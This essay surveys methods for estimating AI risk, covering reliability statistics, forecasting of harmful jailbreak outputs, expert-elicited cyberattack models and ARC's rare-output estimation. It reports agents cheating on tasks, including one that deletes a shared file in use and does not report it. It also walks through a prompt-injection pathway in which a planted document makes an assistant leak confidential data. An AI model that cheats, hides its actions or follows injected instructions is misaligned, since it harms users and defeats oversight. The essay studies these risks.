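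Somebody still has to judge 3 billion answers. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both people and language models can be unreliable judges of whether an agent has cheated. If a judge misses half of all failures, a run with no reported failures supports a bound on the failure rate of 6/n, not 3/n. If the judge also wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, people will have 300,000 false alarms to check. Efroni instead builds ways to cheat into the tasks and has software detect automatically when an agent uses them. This makes counting reliable, but only for those built-in cheats.

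More computing power also doesn't make the test inputs realistic. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, observes that if engineers have misunderstood the demands a system will face, accelerated tests written from the same specification will omit the same demands. Long tasks are also expensive to test. If one agent task costs $1 to run, 3 billion cost $3 billion, and a change to the weights, the system prompt or the filters may require repeating the tests.

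A system's failure rate may be much lower than testing can demonstrate. Bishop cites a common view that realistic testing can demonstrate, at best, a rate between 1 failure in 10,000 hours and 1 in 100,000. If each of 100 critical systems on every airliner failed catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, the world's airliners would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. At the time, they had about 40 accidents a year from all causes. Aircraft software is evidently far more reliable than its tests could prove, but regulators learned this only after it had flown.

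Bishop proposes including the effect of repairs in the risk estimate. If engineers successfully remove a fault with probability 0.1 each time it causes a failure, that fault will cause ten failures on average. If one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident, the expected number of accidents from that fault is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 over the life of the fleet, however high the initial failure rate. The argument assumes that operators ground the fleet until each repair attempt is over and that repairs introduce no new faults. The second assumption is doubtful for a frontier model, since retraining alters its behaviour everywhere, but more plausible for the ordinary code around the model.

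### Starting from what the assessor already believes

Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors conclude more from limited data by combining them with earlier evidence. An ordinary Bayesian analysis begins with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Few assessors could defend one in detail. The conservative method requires only a partial statement of belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000". Many distributions fit this statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the tests.

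For example, suppose the claim to establish is that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. The worst distribution puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where an unacceptable system has its best chance of passing. After n clean trials, confidence in the claim is

(0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ) / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

The number of clean trials that brings this to 95% depends heavily on the starting confidence:

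- with 90% prior confidence, about 830 trials
- with 50%, about 3,270
- with 10%, about 5,710

Good prior evidence can therefore cut the 3,000 trials that the rule of three requires by nearly three quarters. Makers of conventional safety software can get this evidence from their design methods and from checks of the code. For frontier models, the prior is harder to justify. Khlaaf's objection that these methods do not carry over to trained models applies here too, and a good record for last year's model is useful only if there is reason to think the new one is at least as reliable.

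A single failure can also leave a conservative assessor with no confidence in the claim. The statement in the example is consistent with putting the whole 90% on a failure rate of exactly zero, which one failure rules out. With more detailed prior statements the effect is often milder, but *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that in some cases no amount of failure-free operation can make up for one failure. With a Beta distribution, a conventional type of prior, enough failure-free operation always restores confidence.

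The calculation above also assumes that the trials are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao find conditions under which doubts about independence hardly change the conclusion. But in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they show that when the prior evidence is weak, additional failure-free runs can eventually lower a conservative assessor's confidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues take a related approach to language models, using a set of priors and reporting the range of answers. A wide range indicates that the answer depends heavily on the choice of prior.

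### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A test that records only passes and failures does not capture near misses. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt it refuses once might produce a harmful answer on the hundredth try. Jones and colleagues measure the probability that a prompt produces a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability, and use it to forecast failures.

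Suppose testers have 1,000 queries and want to know how bad the worst of 100,000 similar queries will be. They estimate each query's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. They take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that these points will lie close to a straight line. The testers extend the line to estimate the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed.

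Jones and colleagues tested the method by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and forecasting the worst queries from small subsets. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 72% of the time across all their settings. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

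Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word from the harmful instructions. The forecasts in that experiment were right 75% of the time about when the worst query would succeed on more than half of its attempts. The researchers also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed, because many small chances add up.

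An error of a factor of ten is tolerable when the alternative is a test with no failures, which supports almost no conclusions. But the forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test data, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requests requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but they could not check this without generating the billion queries themselves.

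They also assumed that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adjust their attempts to the model's replies. The straight-line extrapolation depends on failures becoming more likely gradually. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, queries without that phrase may give no sign of the problem, and the extrapolation would then miss it.

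### Measured cheating rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing failure rates for many models in one place. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's checks while violating the task's intent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while Faisal reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

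These rates support the claim that, on these 25 scenarios, the tested version of Astra cheated far less often than the tested version of Flash. The gap is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but smaller gaps need more care. Faisal writes that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8% would mean one cheat, with a 95% interval from 0.02% to 4.4%. More variants would narrow the interval, though five runs of one task provide less information than single runs of five different tasks.

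A company that gives Astra a million tasks a day cannot conclude that Astra will cheat 8,000 times a day. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to measure hazards, and nothing links them to the company's mix of tasks. Gray Swan also keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it harder for a customer to judge how closely they resemble its own work.

Published counts make statistical uncertainty easier to assess. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. That is 14.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 17% if the runs are independent. AISI used a language model to detect the cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases. The interval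 accounts only for sampling error, so missed cases could put the true rate above it.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also concludes in its headline that cheating on low-stakes tasks is a sign of worse problems where the stakes are higher. That may be true, but Gray Swan's rates cannot establish it, because they do not measure how cheating changes with the stakes. To estimate the probability of a serious accident, an analyst would still have to work out which acts of cheating could cause one and how often the safeguards around the agent would stop them.

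## The view that risk can be estimated from scenarios and expert judgement

Some researchers would base the whole risk assessment on the sequence of events that leads from a model's behaviour, such as cheating on a task, to a serious accident. They set out this sequence in a tree whose steps are events in the world, such as "attacker obtains working malware". The model's abilities change the probabilities of these steps, but its internal workings do not appear in the tree.

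SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed much of this approach. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), its researchers Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues divide risk modelling into building scenarios and estimating how likely and how harmful each one is. They treat a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities as an input to these estimates, because how much harm an ability can do depends on the setting. For example, a model that writes excellent phishing emails adds little risk at a company where a stolen password is useless without a physical key.

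This makes PRA possible for an opaque model if someone can supply the probabilities. Most steps have few records, so the probabilities come largely from expert judgement.

### From a list of abilities to a report card

Wisakanto and colleagues propose a framework that shows what a full assessment would involve. They favour breadth over detail, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

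Assessors first record which system and version they are assessing, and over what period. They then search for hazards using a taxonomy with four main categories:

- capabilities, such as planning or reasoning
- domain knowledge, such as knowledge of software vulnerabilities
- affordances, meaning the inputs, tools and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access
- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and ecosystems that could suffer harm

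Each category branches into narrower ones, down to individual hazards. For each entry, assessors imagine that one property at its highest plausible level, hold the others fixed, and consider what new harm becomes possible. They look for harm from both competence and incompetence. A model that plans well could help run a large fraud, while one with a poor grasp of cause and effect could give disastrous advice to power plant operators. More thorough assessments also examine pairs of properties because, for example, knowledge of vulnerabilities is more dangerous in a system that can also run code.

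The taxonomy forces assessors to look in places they might have skipped. It doesn't solve the problem of the incomplete list, though, because its lowest levels contain only examples, to which assessors must add their own.

Assessors next trace a pathway from the system to the harm. Suppose a company's AI assistant answers questions by searching the company's documents. An attacker plants a document that contains hidden instructions. The assistant retrieves it while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions, and sends confidential data to the attacker. Assessors can find this pathway by working forward from the assistant's ability to take in new documents, as in an event tree, which is the better method for discovering unfamiliar harms. They can also start from the leak and list what would have to be true for it to happen, as in a fault tree. This keeps the analysis tied to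 harms that matter.

Assessors then assign each scenario a severity band and a likelihood band. The six severity bands run from at least one death, or $10 million of damage, to more than 500 million deaths. Most of the likelihood bands span a factor of ten. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, a scenario gets level 7 if it has a more than 1 in 10 chance of killing at least 700 people, or a chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 of killing at least 500 million.

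Even with wide bands, people find small probabilities hard to judge. The framework gives everyday examples to help, but some are in the wrong band. Rolling a double six three times in a row appears among events with a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, though its chance is 1 in 46,656. Two poker hands, four of a kind and a straight flush, are swapped. Anyone can correct these errors by calculating the odds, but no such calculation exists for "the assistant follows a hidden instruction".

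For every scenario, the assessors log their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, and how much the estimate would change if a critical assumption were wrong. If a red team got past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts, the assessors would record that figure as partial evidence for one step in the scenario and note how the test conditions differed from real use. Later readers can then see where the estimate came from and dispute the relevance of the 30% figure.

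When team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and revise their estimates, and the framework uses the highest estimate that remains. The report card then shows the highest risk level in each group of hazards instead of an average. This keeps a single alarming scenario visible, but the card does not add risks up. A hundred independent scenarios, each with a 1 in 500 chance of killing at least 700 people, would appear as level 5. The chance that at least one of them happens is about 18%, which would be level 7 for a single scenario. A separate table of how many scenarios fall into each band would at least alert the reader to this.

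### Turning benchmark scores into probabilities

The framework leaves assessors to find a probability for each step by whatever means they can. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out SaferAI's more specific procedure, which they developed on cyberattacks. In simplified form, the expected harm per year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

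Suppose 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year at one kind of attack, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $4 million. The expected damage is $40 million a year. If an AI model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $120 million. An assessment that measured only the change in success rate would miss most of that increase.

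In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of attack scenarios. Combining standard lists of attackers, targets and methods gave them 560 possible scenarios, far too many to model, so they kept those that were plausible, representative of past attacks, or likely to change most with AI. The selection leans towards familiar attacks, which Murray and colleagues defend by arguing that new kinds are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That seems reasonable for a one-year estimate of ordinary damage, but much less so for catastrophes.

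For each scenario, the researchers use past incidents to estimate the risk without AI. Then they ask experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably solve a particular benchmark task but usually fails on anything harder, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with access to this model would be to complete a given step of the attack. The experts do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the researchers draw a curve through the estimates. When a new AI model comes out, they can use its benchmark result to read a probability off the curve.

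In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this on one step of an attack on a large company, in which a group creates and deploys malware. They used Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, each listed with the fastest human team's solving time. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. They put the chance at 30% to 35% with the AI models of that time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

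That last range is wide mostly because two discussion groups disagreed. One group thought a model able to solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals, many of whom have limited skills. The other thought a good score shows little because real malware is messier than the puzzles. On a puzzle that had taken the fastest humans about four hours, the first group's final estimates were 55% to 60%, and both estimates from the second group were 33%.

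Everyone in the exercise had the same information about what the imagined AI model could do, so more puzzles would not have settled the matter. Settling it would take an uplift study, in which people attempt a realistic task with and without the AI model. The pilot was also very small. Seven experts answered all the questions, and the researchers excluded two for misreading them. Participants had 15 minutes per puzzle.

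SaferAI combines the steps using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the range the experts gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of total damage. Each draw uses a single expert's answers, to avoid mixing one expert's optimistic estimates with another's pessimistic ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably understates the risk when a few very large attacks cause most of the damage, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack. The method also omits any way an attack could succeed that nobody modelled, and it does not account for the possibility that more criminals will try an attack once it becomes easier.

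### Bayesian networks and thresholds

Krystal Jackson and Deepika Raman, two of the organisers of the expert workshop on risk modelling, made a different proposal with colleagues in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). AI companies' safety policies typically call for stronger safeguards once a model gives "meaningful" or "significant" help to attackers. These words have no agreed meaning, and a model can only be above or below the threshold. The paper proposes replacing these thresholds with a probability that a defined level of harm will occur, calculated with a Bayesian network.

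A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from each quantity to those it influences. Each quantity has a table of probabilities for every combination of states of the quantities that feed into it. This lets analysts represent a shared cause. For example, suppose an attack has four steps, and analysts think it equally likely that a new AI model is very useful to attackers or nearly useless. If it is useful, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and if not, 10% of the time. Averaged over the two cases, every step has a 50% chance. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But the steps succeed or fail together, and the correct answer is

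0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%

This is the same problem as with the two backup pumps, but here the shared cause is something the analysts don't know. SaferAI reduces the error by asking experts to estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. An expert who did this would give 50% for the first step and 82% for the second, since an attacker who has completed one step probably has a useful model. Experts may not adjust their answers by that much.

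The network also provides a rule for updating estimates. Analysts can treat an expert's opinion as equivalent to a number of observations. If an expert gives a step a 20% chance of success and the analysts give this opinion the weight of 10 trials, it counts as two successes and eight failures. If a red team then succeeds in 6 of 10 real trials, the estimate becomes 8 out of 20, or 40%. If the analysts had given the opinion the weight of 90 trials, the same result would have raised the estimate only to 24%. The weight is itself a judgement, but it is recorded, so others can see how much the estimate depends on it.

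Bayesian networks require many estimates. A quantity with ten two-state inputs needs a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, one for each combination of input states. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it is poorly suited to modelling attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

The two proposals use similar methods, since SaferAI also combines its steps in a simple Bayesian network. They differ mainly in purpose. SaferAI's scenarios follow an attack from start to finish and produce an estimate in dollars, which helps a defender decide where to spend money. The threshold network covers the wider set of conditions, including defences, that would make a risk intolerable. It can calculate how close the world is to that threshold, but it can't determine where the threshold should be, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* treats as a question for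 society.

### Four steps, each known to a factor of ten

The document attack on the company's assistant shows how much uncertainty builds up along a pathway. Suppose the assessors can place each step only within one of the framework's bands:

| Step, given that the earlier ones have happened | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker plants a document this year | 0.1 | 1 |
| The assistant retrieves it | 0.1 | 1 |
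| The assistant follows its instructions | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| The filter on outgoing messages misses the leak | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| All four | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

The chance of a leak in a year is somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. This range spans a factor of 10,000 because it comes from multiplying four bands that each span a factor of 10.

A Monte Carlo simulation would give a narrower range. If every value within a band is equally likely on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, high guesses partly cancel low ones, and the middle 90% of results span a factor of only about 80. But the assessors may have misjudged all four steps in the same direction, perhaps because they underrate attackers in general. If the errors move fully together, they don't cancel, and the middle 90% span a factor of about 4,000. A narrow simulated range may therefore reflect an assumption that the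 experts' errors are independent more than knowledge of the risk.

Even the full range is good enough for some decisions, such as which of two assistants to fix first. Suppose the company has a second assistant that handles the same documents but doesn't filter its outgoing messages. The first three steps are the same for both, so their uncertainty cancels out in the comparison. The unfiltered assistant is between 10 and 100 times as likely to leak, so the company should fix it first.

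Assessors can compare safeguards in the same way. If scanning new documents would stop half of the planted ones, it would halve the risk, however large the risk is. If requiring a person to approve messages that contain customer data would stop 95% of leaks, it would cut the risk by a factor of 20. Approval is the better safeguard unless it costs far more, and better still if it also blocks other pathways that end in an outgoing message. These comparisons assume that attackers don't switch to a route that avoids the new safeguard.

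But the result can't show whether the assistant is safe enough. If the company will accept one leak in 10,000 years, the range runs from a hundred times below that rate to a hundred times above it. If 10,000 companies use the same assistant, the expected number of leaks is between one a century and 100 a year. The company also couldn't rank this pathway against an unrelated one whose range overlaps with it.

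### How good are the estimates?

Ideally, someone would compare the estimates with what happened, but the 22 experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues saw no straightforward way to do this for catastrophes, which have not occurred. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, reports of damage vary widely between sources, and incident records rarely show whether the attackers used AI. The comparison is also getting harder because, as AI becomes a normal part of hacking, fewer attacks without it will be available for estimating a baseline.

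Researchers can partly check these estimates by comparing the estimate for a single step with the result of an uplift study, or by varying each estimate to see which ones affect the result. SaferAI also tested one of its expert reviewers by providing 12 baseline probabilities, three of which it had secretly falsified. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can catch large errors in a familiar subject, but the test involved only one reviewer and covered estimates for attacks without AI.

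The workshop participants did not agree on how detailed a risk model should be. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most current risk models treat the quantities as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Including these relationships requires more guesses. Many participants therefore doubted that extra detail was worthwhile with such sparse data, and participants increasingly agreed that the field should maintain several different models of the same risk. Two models' estimates of annual damage might differ tenfold even if the same safeguard helps most in both. That shared result is reassuring only if the models draw on different experts and do not have the same blind spots.

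Experts are also scarce. A single SaferAI risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant field. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and averaged the answers. When they gave it results from two similar benchmarks for the same AI model, its estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Its estimates also closely matched those of one of two human expert groups. These results show that the method is consistent, but they don't establish that it is accurate, because the human groups disagreed with each other. Jackson and colleagues add that using language models to judge the danger of language models is somewhat circular, especially if future ones have a reason to give reassuring answers.

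Forecasts of an AI catastrophe as a whole vary even more than estimates of single steps. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, reports expert figures of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Individual estimates from people in the field run from 10% to 25%. Part of the gap may come from different definitions and dates rather than disagreement, but it is too wide for a risk analyst to use a single expert estimate the way they would use a pump's failure rate.

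Forecasters' record on AI progress is not encouraging. In the institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records on other subjects gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This casts doubt on the probability assigned to any step in a scenario that depends on how soon an ability will appear. It doesn't show that the same people underestimate catastrophe, which also depends on what people and governments do with the technology. The institute's automated dashboard of September 2026 makes forecasts easier to update, but there are still no catastrophes to score them against.

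### Whether to state a number

Critics can fairly object that a number with no track record does harm. "2%" looks like a measurement, so a reader may give it the trust that people have developed in reactor figures over decades. The workshop participants partly agreed, warning that a detailed model built on weak data gives a false sense of accuracy. A developer could also choose favourable assumptions and present the result as science.

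The usual reply is that anyone who makes a decision already relies on a probability, stated or not. Suppose a developer expects to gain $1 billion from releasing a model, and the worst accident would cost $1 trillion. If the developer weighs only expected gains and losses, releasing the model makes sense only if the chance of that accident is below 1 in 1,000. A developer who releases the model on this basis without giving a figure still assumes the chance is that low, but the assumption is harder for others to challenge.

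The argument shows that the developer's choice implies an upper limit on the probability, but not that anyone has good grounds for believing the limit holds. A cautious developer might also refuse to weigh gains against losses in this way when the loss is irreversible and falls on other people.

A better reason for stating numbers is that they can turn out to be wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers know they need to revise it. Almost any outcome is consistent with a prediction that risk will rise "significantly". Checking predictions against outcomes works well for frequent harms such as fraud, where a track record could build up within a few years. For catastrophes, only the earlier steps of a pathway can be checked this way.

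Insurers have priced terrorism, a risk of this kind, partly on expert judgement about likely targets and methods. After the attacks of September 2001, they had few comparable losses to learn from, and terrorists, like hackers, can change their targets in response to defences. Many insurers stopped offering cover but later sold it again. An insurer that charges $1,000 a year for $1 million of cover is betting that the chance of a total loss in that year is below 1 in 1,000.

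So businesses can act on such probabilities without a long record of losses. But the insurers also limited how much they would pay and could change their prices each year, and under a 2002 law the US government agreed to share the largest losses. An insurer that sets its price too low also loses its own money, whereas much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that made the estimate. That is a strong reason to have someone other than the developer check the estimate, and the workshop participants wanted those checks to come from organisations that do not also sell services to the developer.

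## The view that probabilities should be derived from the model's internals or from proofs

Rasmussen's team estimated how often reactors would melt down from the failure rates of pumps and valves, without waiting for meltdowns to happen. Some researchers want to do something similar for a neural network, by calculating the probability of a dangerous output from the network's weights. They argue that only a calculation or a proof can support a claim that this probability is very low, because the dangerous output might not appear in any practical number of trials.

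Much of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the quantity to be estimated as

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

D is a probability distribution over inputs, M(x) is the model's output on input x, and C is a rule that gives 1 if the output belongs to a forbidden set and 0 otherwise. The probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D is Zhao's probability of failure on demand in different notation. The new requirement is to specify D and C exactly enough for a computer to use them.

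A calculation can give a probability where sampling fails. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. No existing computer can find an input that produces a string chosen in advance, so testers could run the function for centuries without seeing that string. But if they treat the output bits as fair coin tosses, they can calculate its probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

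### Presuming independence

Nobody has proved that the bits behave like coin tosses, so the estimate relies on what *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls a heuristic argument. If an analyst knows the probabilities of two events but nothing about how they are related, the best guess for the probability that both happen is the product of the two. The analyst revises that guess if someone points out a connection between the events.

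Their main example comes from prime numbers. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. If whether x is prime is independent of whether x + 2 is prime, both will be prime for about one x in 85. The same reasoning gives the same answer for x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

The error is smaller for x and x + 2. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other connections lower that chance, and all the known connections together raise the original estimate by about 30%. An analyst who noticed only the first connection would have replaced an estimate about 25% too low with one about 50% too high. Christiano and colleagues accept that a valid argument can sometimes make an estimate worse. They also point out that the stated probability accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that someone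 has overlooked a connection.

This is a serious weakness for risk assessment. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the three are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and a few million samples are enough to estimate it. But if a shared cause triggers all three conditions once in 10 million inputs, the probability is about 10⁻⁷, or 100 billion times higher. The two backup pumps had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

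ARC hopes that the connections can be found. Engineering drawings don't show a manufacturing defect shared by two pumps, but a network's weights contain everything that connects two parts of its computation, and developers have all the weights. The difficulty is recognising which of the billions of weights matter.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton tested whether any method could estimate such probabilities in practice. They fed eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled Spanish, to three small language models with one, two and four layers. The methods had to estimate how often a model would pick a particular token as the most likely to come next. For each model and kind of text, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and kept tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.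 Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, so few that simply counting how often the token came up would almost always have found nothing.

They compared two families of methods. Importance sampling concentrates the tests on inputs that a search has found to make the token more likely, then weights the results to correct for that selection. Activation extrapolation records the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) on ordinary inputs and fits a distribution to them, so it doesn't need to find inputs that make the token more likely. The better of its two versions splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part as though they were independent. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

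Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both did better than simple counting, although one extrapolation method, which fitted a bell curve, was only barely better. But importance sampling works only if its search finds an example of the failure. It would fail on SHA-256, and probably also on a model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase. This is one reason ARC has continued to work on methods that don't rely on finding such an example.

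In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found problems with both families of methods. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate the probability, since uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted each method's raw estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a deployed model.

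Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance, given the step before, make up a one-in-a-billion event, and researchers can estimate each step's chance from a modest number of samples. The samples are artificial activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the fit. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate.

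A safety assessor would usually prefer an estimate that errs high. But nobody would know the true probability for a frontier model, so nobody could check which way a method erred. Both studies also dealt with a single forbidden token, which a developer could simply block. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about probably involves long outputs or a series of actions.

### Estimates without a single run

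In 2025, ARC settled on the more measurable goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. It conjectures that this is possible for every network, given the right explanation of the network's structure. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a person, since only an algorithm has to use it.

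ARC's algorithm is not allowed to assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Someone who treated those inputs as a random sample would infer that the network nearly always outputs 1. The algorithm would use the observed outputs for those 100 inputs and keep its earlier estimate for the rest, unless the explanation gave a reason to change it. This makes sense for a network that might behave well only when it detects a test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary one.

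Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved the goal for one type of network, simple layered networks with random weights. Their algorithm starts with the mean, spread and correlations of the inputs, and uses the weights to calculate how each layer in turn changes these statistics, without ever running an input through the network. It can also track finer statistics that describe how far the values in the network depart from a bell curve, which generally makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

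On networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, using the same amount of arithmetic. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The advantage was greatest for rare events. Using roughly the arithmetic of 5,695 sampled runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, whereas sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

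But a network with random weights has not learned anything. Training creates specific dependencies between neurons, and the algorithm would have to be told which ones to track. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, extending it to trained networks, to be much harder. The Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes that also uses random networks.

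*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, shows how much harder trained networks are. One of them has ten parameters, reads two numbers and picks out the smaller. ARC's researchers worked out from its weights that in some cases it compares the numbers with a mismatch of about 1 part in 2,000, and so gets the answer wrong when they are nearly equal. From this they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. A risk assessor would want this kind of failure probability, derived from how the trained network works.

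The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. A larger one, with 432 parameters, finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC has worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do, but can't use that to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does.

Frontier models may have trillions of parameters. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *returning to arc* that nobody can predict from the workings of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 how often it will solve a simple type of maths problem, and that the only way to find out is to run it. Worden made the same observation about neural networks and concluded that no tractable theory of a large one could exist. Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he sees less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than finding the network itself. He gives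 ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He has chosen to work on the project, so an outsider could reasonably give a lower estimate.

### Proofs about networks

Unlike a heuristic estimate, a valid proof doesn't change when someone notices another connection. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of small networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They proved, for instance, that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, one of these networks will always advise a strong right turn. Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove something narrower, such as that tiny changes to one picture will not change its label.

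The aircraft networks take only a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed, so "near" and "from the left" can be defined as ranges of those numbers. Nobody can define "a request for help with a crime" this way. Proofs also become much longer as networks grow, unless the prover can use some understanding of how the network works.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested that idea on small one-layer transformers that pick the largest number in a list. If the list has four numbers between 0 and 99, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, possible lists, and running the model on all of them would prove exactly how accurate it is. Suppose researchers discover that the model gives the most weight to the largest number and then copies it. They can check for each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers that the larger one gets more weight, and for each of the 100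 numbers that the model copies it correctly. They must then show that the other numbers in the list have too little influence to change the answer. If they can't show this for a list, they have to count it as a possible error, so the accuracy they can guarantee is lower than the true one.

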